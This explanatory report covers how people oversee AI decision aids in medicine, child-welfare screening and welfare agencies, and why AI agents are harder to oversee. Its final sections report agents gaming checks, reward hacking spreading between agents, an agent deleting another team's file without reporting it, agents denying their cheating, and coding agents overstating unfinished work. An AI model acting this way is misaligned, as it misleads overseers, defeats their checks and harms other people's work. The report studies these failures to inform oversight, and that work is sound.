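AI Consult used a model from 2024, and newer systems are much stronger. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in which its system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI diagnosed 83% correctly, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

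This gap is much larger than the one in the hypothetical hospital described earlier. By the same reasoning, a physician who always overrode the AI on the emergency cases would correct about 9 diagnoses in every 100 and change about 42 from right to wrong. The real balance is probably worse, because cases the AI gets wrong are often hard for the physician too.

The study is a limited guide to practice because specialists would normally handle many of the hardest cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Penda's trial shows that better decisions on paper may not measurably improve health.

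A physician may still contribute a great deal by making sure the AI has the right facts. In *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026) argue that many impressive results depend on complete histories that clinicians have already gathered and tidied up. They cite an experiment with 1,298 members of the public in which older models, including GPT-4o, identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when given the full description. When people described the problem to the models in conversation, the figure was below 34.5%. They also cite a simulation of headache consultations in which models recognised that they could not yet decide in 5.2% of cases, and in only 13.8% after researchers removed 80% of the information.

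Sivanathan and colleagues discuss this weakness in AI that assesses patients with little or no involvement from a clinician, but it also affects tools that only read notes. If an officer does not ask whether a headache came on suddenly, the notes may contain nothing that points to a brain haemorrhage. Better notes do not fully solve the problem. When Abaluck and colleagues gave their model the clinic doctor's observations instead of the health worker's, its suggestions about tests improved, but those about medicines did not improve significantly. MAI-DxO may be less vulnerable because it can ask questions, although a simulated patient is likely to answer more clearly than a real one who is frightened or confused.

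Microsoft plans a hospital study. Besides including a comparison with the AI alone, it could record separately when a physician corrected a diagnosis and when they supplied a fact the AI lacked.

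## How do caseworkers use AI scores and recommendations?

Unlike Penda's clinical officers, who have the patient in front of them when an alert appears, child-welfare screeners must decide from a phone call and some old records whether to send an investigator to a family's home. In a growing number of US counties, they also see a risk score. If they miss a dangerous case, a child may be hurt, but a needless investigation can frighten a family that has done nothing wrong.

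### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. State law requires the county to investigate every call that alleges abuse as the state defines it. Staff use the tool for the remaining calls, which mostly allege neglect, when choosing whether to "screen in" the family for investigation or "screen out" the call.

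*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the first version of the tool. A screener took the call, looked up the family in the county's records, judged the danger and then ran the tool. One model predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. Another predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years if it did. Each model scored every child in the household from 1 (lowest risk) to 20 (highest), and the screen showed only the single highest score. If one child scored 1 for a new report and 15 for foster care, and a sibling scored 10 and 3, the screener saw a 15.

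The screener then made a recommendation, and a supervisor made the final decision. A foster-care score of 18 or more triggered what the county called a "mandatory" screen-in, though a supervisor could still screen the family out after documenting the reason.

Later versions of the tool predict only removal from the home. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, explain that when a household with a child aged 16 or under scores above 17, the screener now sees a high-risk notice without the number. Investigation is then the default, and only a supervisor can approve a different decision. A low-risk notice recommends screening out some families with low scores and no young children, but the screener can refer them for investigation without approval. The investigators who visit the homes never see the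 score.

### When the tool showed the wrong scores

For more than a year after its launch, the tool miscalculated some scores because its database queries sometimes returned zeros where a family had a history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this error to study whether people follow a wrong score. They calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores staff saw and the decisions staff made.

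Staff took the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of cases both before and after its launch, but they chose different ones. Among cases that qualified for a mandatory flag under the tool's rules, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Staff used their own judgment as well as the score. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The investigators' findings supported these choices. More than half of the investigated families with underestimated scores went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

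Staff did less well with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the cases that the screen flagged as mandatory, and 57% of those it flagged by mistake. By the standard of hit rates and false alarms described earlier, they had some ability to recognise these errors, but not much.

The study is strong evidence that people can limit the damage from a faulty score, but it doesn't show that they noticed the fault. Screeners had read the correct records before they ran the tool, so their judgement could have matched the correct score because both drew on the same information. In that case, families were protected because staff had already formed their own view, rather than because anyone scrutinised the score.

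The tool kept showing wrong scores until December 2017, so the staff's good decisions on individual cases did not lead to a quick repair. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have caught the glitch if the tool had displayed the facts behind each score. They also warn that staff might then have trusted the displayed facts and stopped checking the original records. These screeners had learned to read the records before the tool existed, and screeners who have always had a score may be less able to work without one.

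### Did the screeners make decisions fairer?

Cheng and colleagues compared the staff's decisions with what the tool would have done alone, under a hypothetical policy of investigating every family with a score of 15 or more. The county has never had such a policy. In their first analysis, the shares of Black and white children investigated differed by 9 percentage points under the staff's decisions and would have differed by 20 points under the policy.

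The county then sent the researchers a better dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, repeated the work with it and got these results:

| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
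| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The title of the original study says that workers reduced disparities, but the gap is almost the same in the first two rows. Following the tool at that cut-off would have more than doubled the gap. Staff prevented that increase, which is valuable, but they kept the gap near its earlier level rather than reducing it.

The hypothetical policy would also have investigated the families of about 59% of Black and white children combined, compared with 47% in practice. This higher rate doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, because in the original data the tool alone produced a larger gap at every cut-off the researchers tried.

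Cheng and colleagues also watched and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors to learn why they departed from the score. Staff said they considered the whole situation and allowed for the tool's limits. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a plain-language account of the research, describes a worker who checked the parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse and considered a prison term from ten years earlier irrelevant. If such old records are more common among Black families, discounting them would narrow the racial gap even if the worker never thought about race.

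The tool alone was more accurate than the staff in the first analysis (51.0% to 46.5%), but with the new data the staff were more accurate (50.4% to 48.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. They are right not to, because they counted an investigation as correct if the child later entered foster care or someone soon reported the child again. Staff were not trying to predict either event, and their decisions affected both.

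Rittenhouse and colleagues instead examined whether the county's decisions changed when it began using the tool. Two of the three researchers helped to develop the tool. They analysed 79,725 referrals (reports about a family) from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, referrals involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than those involving white children. This gap then shrank by 3.3 points. The racial gap in removals from the home within three months shrank by about 1.7 points, roughly half.

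These findings can be reconciled with Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that the tool would have widened the gap if people hadn't intervened, because the two studies make different comparisons. Rittenhouse and colleagues compare people with the tool to people without it, while Cheng and colleagues compare people with the tool to the tool alone. A tool that does worse than its users on some measure can still help them improve.

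The studies differ on how much changed after the launch. Stapleton and colleagues' figures imply that the gap fell by only 0.7 points, but they cover a shorter period and count children instead of referrals. The longer study controls for more factors, but neither is a randomised trial, and other changes in the county could have affected the results. Rittenhouse and colleagues found the effect mainly among the highest scores, where investigation is the default, so the default may have mattered more than the score itself.

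### A trial that followed the children into hospital

None of these studies can show whether children were safer. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested this in a large Colorado county that used a similar tool. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to discuss new referrals. The tool scored each child from 1 to 20 on the risk of entering foster care within two years. The score was based mostly on the family's past contact with child welfare and did not take the new allegation into account.

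In a trial covering 4,681 children from November 2020 to March 2022, a computer randomly determined for each household whether the team could see the score. Teams didn't have to use the score, but their notes show they consulted it in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

Grimon and Mills matched the children to hospital records from the whole state. They built an index of harm from six kinds of visit that doctors and researchers associate with maltreatment, such as injuries, exposure to drugs and emergencies that better care could have prevented. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower among children whose teams could see the score (p = 0.046). These children also had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17, although this difference alone narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.068). The effect was largest among the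 worst-off children. About 1.5% of children in the group without scores were among the most harmed 1% of the whole sample, and access to the score cut this share by 60%.

This trial is the best evidence in the field that a score can help caseworkers protect children, but it is not conclusive. The researchers registered the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the index that combines them or the analysis of the most harmed children. The trial also found no clear change in how often people reported the children again or the agency removed them from home.

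Surprisingly, teams investigated about 30% of referrals with or without the score, and they were hardly more likely to investigate a child with a high score than one with a low score. The benefit seems to have come from better choices about which referrals to investigate. Grimon and Mills analysed the teams' notes and suggest that a quick summary of the family's history freed the team to think about what had changed at home. This is plausible, since the gains came mainly in complicated cases. However, the trial randomised access to the score, so it can show that access helped but not why.

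Grimon and Mills also conclude that teams with the score did better than the score alone would have. Legal and practical constraints ruled out a group in which the tool made the decisions, so they had to estimate what would have happened. This makes the conclusion less certain than the comparison between teams.

The results on race need even more caution. Teams that did not see the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-average score than other children with similar scores, while teams that saw it investigated both groups at about the same rate. But the sample included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant narrowing of health gaps between disadvantaged children and others. Grimon and Mills traced that result to a software error. The corrected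 estimates still point towards smaller gaps, but they could be due to chance.

In a second trial, supervisors responded more directly to the score. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors saw a score beside the usual case records. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial gaps widened.

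The studies are hard to compare because they measure different things, and each outcome has its own weakness.

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Weakness of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Cases with wrong and right scores on the screen | Whether staff investigated | The standard is the tool's own corrected score |
| Stapleton and colleagues | Staff with the tool, and the tool alone | Racial gap in investigations | A gap can reflect bias or a difference in need |
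| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Staff before and after the launch | Racial gaps in investigations and removals | Both are decisions by officials, not harm to children |
| Grimon and Mills | Teams with and without the score, at random | Hospital visits | Much maltreatment never leads to a hospital visit, and most injuries have other causes |
| Baron and colleagues | Supervisors with and without the score, at random | Placements, services and later reports | A report depends on someone noticing, and foster care changes who sees the child |

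### What caseworkers say when the score appears

Records of decisions cannot show how people interpreted a score. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) obtained word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers discussing real cases. The recordings come from Douglas County, Colorado, soon after it introduced a tool much like the one in Grimon and Mills's trial. They cover 207 referrals in 41 meetings, and access to the score was randomly assigned by meeting. The teams spent an average of about 12 minutes on each referral.

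When a score matched the team's view, the team welcomed it and moved on. Nobody in the transcripts questioned a score that confirmed a decision.

Caseworkers mostly ignored scores in the middle of the range. One team that was unsure about a complicated case looked up the score, an 8, and learned nothing from it. Another caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and a third described middling scores as useless. But an 8 was informative, because children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of entering foster care within two years, compared with 35% for children with a score of 20. The screen displayed these percentages, yet the caseworkers discussed only the 1-to-20 score. They appear to have assumed that a score near the middle of the scale meant medium risk.

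Extreme scores got more attention, but when one contradicted the team's judgment, the caseworkers usually found reasons to discount it. They said that the tool relied too heavily on the past, gave too much weight to things like alcohol, or didn't account for the circumstances. Many of these reasons were sound. One team, for example, screened out a family with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the old concerns. Other reasons were based on mistakes, such as believing that the score included the parents' criminal records, which were available to the caseworkers but not to the tool.

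Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse that lacked important details. A score of 16 prompted a caseworker to point out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to pass on a new allegation of sexual abuse to colleagues who were already looking into the family.

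Across the referrals, the score and the decision were not significantly linked (p = 0.72), but with so few cases, a moderate effect is still possible. The caseworkers were also new to the tool and knew that researchers were recording them.

As in Douglas County, scores rarely dictated decisions in the county Grimon and Mills studied, yet children there seem to have benefited. This may be partly because teams there got the score earlier. Someone read it out after the allegation and before the team deliberated, when it could still change which questions people asked. Douglas County teams opened the score after discussing the case and reaching a view, so it could only confirm or challenge that view. No study has tested this explanation in child welfare, and Green and Chen's experiment, described earlier, is slight evidence against it, since people did a little better when they made their own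 estimate first.

Small effects on individual decisions can also be hard to detect across the wider system. *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) found that adopting risk-scoring tools in 121 counties across eight states reduced confirmed maltreatment among investigated children by about 1%. The fall was concentrated among lower-risk, Black and Hispanic children. It could mean that fewer families faced unfounded findings or that investigators missed more real cases.

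### Is ignoring a score a form of oversight?

Ignoring a score can be oversight if the caseworker has a reason. The team that set aside the score of 19 had compared it with facts about the family and found that it reflected old concerns. The team that was indifferent to an 8 made its decision without assessing the score. In both cases, a log would record only that the team saw a score and made its own decision.

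When a tool breaks, caseworkers who ignore it protect families from its errors but don help anyone correct them. If a fault had given every family in Douglas County a score between 8 and 12, the teams would probably have carried on as usual, and few families would have suffered. But a team that expects nothing from a mid-range score has no reason to report one, so the fault could have lasted for months, as one did in Allegheny County.

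Caseworkers also oversee the AI unevenly. The Douglas County teams examined a score only when it differed from their own assessment, so nobody looked again if the team and the tool both underestimated a danger. Penda's clinical officers had the same difficulty when the AI's feedback supported a mistake they had already made.

Caseworkers showed some curiosity about the scores, and agencies could build on it. The Douglas County teams sometimes guessed the score before opening it. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research in which Allegheny's screeners, who had been told little about how their tool worked, also made a game of learning about it. Guessing is a good way to notice something odd, because when a caseworker expects an 8 and sees a 15, either the guess or the score doesn't account for something. But in the Douglas County transcripts, a caseworker who had guessed 8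 and saw a 15 stuck with the 8. It would have been useful to ask which records had produced the 15.

### What staff in benefit offices can see and change

Research on oversight has focused on the mental limits that make people rely too much on automation. Sztandar-Sztanderska's *How Context Matters* argues that this research leaves out the conditions in which welfare staff work, and offers a framework for studying how those conditions affect their ability to supervise an automated system. AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project on automated welfare, reports that new systems often shift caseworkers' tasks and responsibilities while the demands on them keep changing.

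The child-welfare studies support this view. Allegheny's screeners could make up for wrong scores because they had the original records, experience reading them and a supervisor with the power to override. None of these is a mental trait, and a benefits agency can remove all of them when it automates a process. Two large failures occurred where staff could not see the relevant facts or act on them, and where the people affected had to prove the system wrong.

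### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic, not machine learning. From the mid-2010s, the government compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the tax records gave only totals for longer periods. When people did not supply further details, the system spread the total evenly over the fortnights and treated any difference from their reported income as a possible overpayment.

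Suppose Hana earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Her income averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so the system would calculate that she had A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits, when she had actually earned nothing.

Before the scheme, a compliance officer would normally have looked into such a mismatch and could have asked the employer for pay records. A payslip would have exposed the error at once. The automated process shifted most of this checking from staff to the person who received the letter, who might need payslips from several years earlier. Some officers warned their superiors that the debts were wrong, but they could not change the method themselves, and those who could did not act on the warnings.

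In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated in this way was unlawful. A judge later said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 430,000 people. In 2023 the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "crude and cruel". Having a person approve each letter would not have helped much if that person had seen only the averaged figure, because the arithmetic was correct but relied on a false assumption.

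### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in 2020, during the pandemic, paying 350 rand a month to adults with almost no income. The South African Social Security Agency took applications online and checked them automatically against government databases and, later, bank accounts. An applicant could fail because a database still listed an old job. The bank check could count money from a relative as income, even if it was a loan or was meant for someone else.

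A local official who knew that an applicant was destitute could do little with that knowledge, because the agency relied on the matches and not on a caseworker's assessment. Applicants could ask for a reconsideration, but they could not submit new evidence, such as proof that a database had wrongly listed them as employed, so the appeal largely repeated the original check.

In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled against the government in a case brought by the Institute for Economic Justice, a research organisation, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants. The court struck down several of the rules, including the requirement to apply online, the broad treatment of money received as income and the ban on new evidence in appeals. The government sought leave to appeal, which normally suspends a court order in South Africa.

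Under Robodebt, people received demands for money they did not owe, while the South African checks led to people being refused grants they qualified for. Wrongful refusals are harder for an agency to notice, because someone who is refused a small grant online may just stop applying, whereas a person who receives a false debt may complain loudly.

### The UK's test on Universal Credit

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is now testing AI at an earlier stage, when it chooses whose benefits to check. Universal Credit is the country's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that the DWP reviews Universal Credit claims it thinks may involve overpayment, underpayment or fraud.

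In December 2024 a minister told Parliament that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) did not use algorithmic risk scoring to select Universal Credit claims for review, according to the answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024). IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November 2026 that the DWP was testing a model to identify claims for review. The department says staff will make all decisions. The report also describes concerns about bias, transparency and stress for claimants.

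A parliamentary answer a month earlier could give a different impression. The MP Ben Spencer had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals had proved justified, and how the results differed between groups protected by equality law. The reply of 22 October, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This can be consistent with the test, because a Targeted Case Review checks a claim's accuracy and is not a fraud investigation. But the same answer lists these reviews among the department's measures against fraud, and a review can uncover fraud, so the reply does not rule out AI leading to a fraud investigation indirectly, through a review.

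The answer included none of the figures Spencer requested, which are needed to judge the safeguard. A promise that staff will make all the decisions applies only after the model has selected a claim. Being selected already affects claimants, who have to go through a review and may worry about losing the money. The selection also determines which claims staff see, so they can clear a claimant the model wrongly flagged but will never come across an incorrect claim it missed.

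Correct decisions by staff could even hide bias in how the model selects claims for review. Suppose it selects 10% of the accurate claims from one group and 5% of those from another, and staff then clear all of these claimants. The final decisions would contain no errors, yet people with accurate claims in the first group would be twice as likely to face a review. Only comparing the groups would reveal this, as with the unfair refusals described earlier.

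The DWP has promised analysis of this kind before. The Stack reported that officials told a parliamentary committee they would set standards independent of the teams running the models, have separate analysts oversee the checks, and include publishable results in the annual accounts. Officials also said publishing too much could help fraudsters. The department was then using one machine-learning system, for advance payments of Universal Credit, and developing others.

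That is a fair reason to keep the model's exact warning signs secret, but it hardly applies to the share of selected claims that turn out to be correct, or to how that share varies by age, disability or ethnicity. A limited test is a good time to collect these figures. If the DWP also selected some claims at random, and staff reviewed both groups without knowing how each claim was chosen, it could learn whether the model finds more errors than random selection does and which errors the model misses.

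## Why is an AI agent harder to oversee than a single recommendation?

A caseworker who doubts a risk score can compare that one number with the family's records. An AI agent's answer is harder to check because it comes from many steps. Suppose a manager at ARMMAN asks an agent whether calls are helping women in a new region. The agent interviews health workers, cleans the call records, writes a statistical model and reports that the calls work. The manager reads that one sentence but probably never sees the dozens of choices it depends on.

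An early mistake can make every later step wrong. Suppose the records cover 1,000 women, and the listening time is blank for 300 of them because they never picked up the phone. The agent takes the blanks for faulty entries and deletes them. Of the remaining 700 women, 420 are engaged, so the agent reports 60% engagement when the true figure is 42%. The code runs and the division is correct, so to find the mistake, someone has to look at the cleaned data and know what a blank means.

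### What the overseer has to follow

| Part of the work | What the overseer has to judge | How it could go wrong at ARMMAN |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Whether the steps would answer the question | The agent compares women who answered calls with women who didn't, although the two groups already differed |
| Tool calls (the agent's use of other software) | Whether the agent chose the right tool and settings | A database search leaves out one district |
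| Intermediate data | Whether the data still describe the women | The agent deletes the blanks |
| Final claim | Whether the results support it | "The calls work", when chance could explain the difference |

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that an overseer also has to review the agent's written reasoning and its messages to other agents, all of which appear faster than anyone can read them. These records can also mislead, because agents sometimes make up a tool or misstate what a tool returned, and their written reasoning may not reflect what led to an action.

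Testing an AI agent beforehand helps less than testing a risk score. A county can run a risk score on thousands of old cases, but an agent chooses its own steps, so nobody can list every sequence of steps it might take. An agent may also have overwritten a file or messaged hundreds of mothers before anyone reads its report, whereas a risk score changes nothing until someone acts on it.

### How errors build up

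If an agent takes *n* independent steps and each succeeds with probability *p*, all of them succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. For 50 steps that are each 99% reliable, this is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%.

| Reliability of each step | All 10 steps right | All 50 steps right | All 200 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59.9% | 7.7% | Under 0.1% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 81.9% |

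The table shows why an agent that does well on short tasks may do badly on long ones. It doesn't predict how often a real agent will fail, because the steps in a real task are not independent.

An agent can correct some of its own errors. When its code crashes, it sees the error message and can try again. If it repairs four out of every five errors, the reliability of each step rises from 99% to 99.8%, and all 50 steps end up right about 90% of the time. But deleting the blanks produces no error message, so nothing prompts the agent to reconsider.

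An agent's errors also tend to cluster in the same runs. Suppose an agent misreads the task in 2% of its runs and gets half the steps wrong in each of those. On average, 99% of its steps would still be correct, but all the errors would fall in that 2% of runs. Since the wrong steps in a run would all follow from the same misreading, they might look consistent.

When several agents share work, one agent's fault can also spread to the others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The experiments used 20,111 agents built on six leading models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An agent that builds on another's work is therefore a poor independent check on it.

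### Do people find the errors?

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants who worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays its plan, its actions and screenshots.

In the first study, people who ran errands with the agent's help got a wrong result in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items in the basket when there were two, and the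 participant believed it.

The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each summary was tested on different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable. A process can look reasonable even when the agent has carried out one step badly.

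The third study compared the original display with a new one that linked the checklist to the full log. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, half of which had wrong answers. The counts in the first two rows are inferred from the published averages.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
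| Average time per task | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display made people faster and more confident, but they caught no more errors than with the original display. Accuracy rose slightly only because nobody rejected a correct answer, whereas people using the original display had done so twice.

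All these differences are uncertain because there were so few participants. The conditions were also unusual, since half the answers were wrong, which should have made people suspicious. Many participants redid the task themselves in a browser, which few managers would do every day. A ticket price is also much easier to check than a statistical model of mothers' listening habits.

### How many approvals would a small non-profit face?

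Suppose a non-profit gives an agent eight tasks a day, each with 50 steps. The table shows how long one manager would spend on approvals at two speeds. The slower speed, 230 seconds per approval, is roughly how long Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants took to judge a finished task.

| What the manager approves | Approvals a day | At 230 seconds each | At 15 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
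| Every step | 400 | 25.6 hours | 1.7 hours |
| One step in ten | 40 | 2.6 hours | 10 minutes |
| Final results only | 8 | 31 minutes | 2 minutes |

A single step usually takes less time to check than a whole task, though a reward function could take longer. Even so, nobody could carefully check 400 steps a day. A reviewer could check the final results in half an hour, but by then the data no longer contains the blanks.

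The middle option looks manageable but would be monotonous. If 99% of the steps are right, a manager who reviews 40 a day will see a wrong one about twice a week. Like the airport screeners described earlier, the manager would have little reason to expect a problem in any particular request.

### How overseeing can wear down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that this kind of work damages the abilities it requires. They describe approval fatigue, in which people who face one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. People also lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening and what it implies. A manager who interrupts other work to answer a request has to reconstruct what the agent has been doing. One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study found it hard to go back and check after not doing so right away.

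Skills fade over time. A manager who no longer cleans data may forget what a blank entry means, and a new employee who has always used an agent may never learn.

Mitchell and colleagues trace the argument to *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial control. Automation takes over routine work and leaves people to step in when something unusual happens. But operators keep their skills and their feel for the process by doing that routine work. As automation improves, they get less practice and the problems left to them get harder.

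An overseer's inattention may also make the next version of an AI agent harder to oversee. Developers often train and evaluate agents using people's approval. If a tired manager approves a plan without reading it, the approval still counts as a success, so training could favour confident summaries that are easy to approve without checking the plan.

This position paper draws its evidence from other research. Some of the evidence on agents comes from programmers' accounts of their own boredom, and a brain-activity study it cites was about writing essays with a chatbot. The training effect is a plausible prediction that nobody has yet measured in an organisation like ARMMAN.

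One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people something to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. The tasks do differ, but people may still be able to learn the new one. It is also hard to tell fatigue from justified trust, because a manager who objects less often may have stopped reading or may be using a better agent.

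### A measurement of lost skill

The best-known direct measurement comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. They counted how often the doctors, working without the AI, found adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer.

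*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unassisted examinations (28.4%) in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months afterwards. That is a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the patients were comparable, the doctors were missing about one in five of the patients whose adenomas they would have found before.

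The study was not randomised, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, and the season or some other change at the centres could have affected the results. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also advises caution about blaming the AI alone. The review found no other study with direct evidence on whether clinicians lose skills this way.

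Other research on colonoscopy suggests the opposite. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's findings a reassuring signal. The Polish result is a good reason to measure people's unassisted work after an AI is introduced, but it is too weak to establish that skills generally decline. It is also unclear how far the result applies to agents. The doctors in the Polish study still performed every examination themselves, whereas someone who hands a whole analysis to an agent gets no practice, so the loss of skill could be greater.

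### Why an agent's report of success is weak evidence

A manager with little time will read the final report first, and perhaps nothing else. How far that report deserves trust depends heavily on the model behind the agent. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. As Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains, the test puts each model through 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. These are some of the results:

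| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using, then finished without filing a report. Anyone who checked only the free space would have counted the task as a success.

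Small differences in the table could be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance cannot explain the gap between the top and bottom scores. A non-profit that has learned to trust one agent cannot assume that its replacement is as trustworthy, even if both come from the same company.

Overseers can't count on an agent to admit that it cheated. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which agents had to find a piece of text hidden in a simulated computer system. Every model tried to cheat at least sometimes. When the researchers asked about it afterwards, the models did not reliably acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI notes that some models may have misunderstood the rules, but a manager who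 relied on their accounts would be misled either way.

Serious misreporting seems much less common in everyday work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used a language model to examine about 8,600 real programming sessions. It found severe overselling, such as declaring unfinished work complete, in 1.8% of sessions from a public collection and 0.1% of those at Transluce, the organisation that ran the study. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of software tests after deleting one it had failed to convert. These rates leave out milder exaggeration. They also come from programming, where users can often run the code to see whether it works, whereas ARMMAN could not check a claim about mothers' health that way.

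Logs are better evidence than the agent's own summary. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation organisation METR, includes five cases in which an agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs in any of the incidents, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. An organisation needs someone to read the logs to benefit from this.

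### Could better agents or AI checkers reduce the work?

One reply to these worries is that stronger agents will need fewer checks, and the arithmetic supports this. If an agent's reliability rises from 99% to 99.9% per step, a non-profit that runs eight 50-step tasks a day goes from about three flawed tasks a day to about two a week. Some newer models also cheat less. According to Faisal, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%.

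However, AISI found no clear relation between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and thinks the way developers train a model matters a great deal. So before reducing checks, an organisation needs evidence of how the particular model behaves, as well as a higher score on difficult tasks. Bainbridge's argument also implies that people who see fewer failures get less practice in dealing with them.

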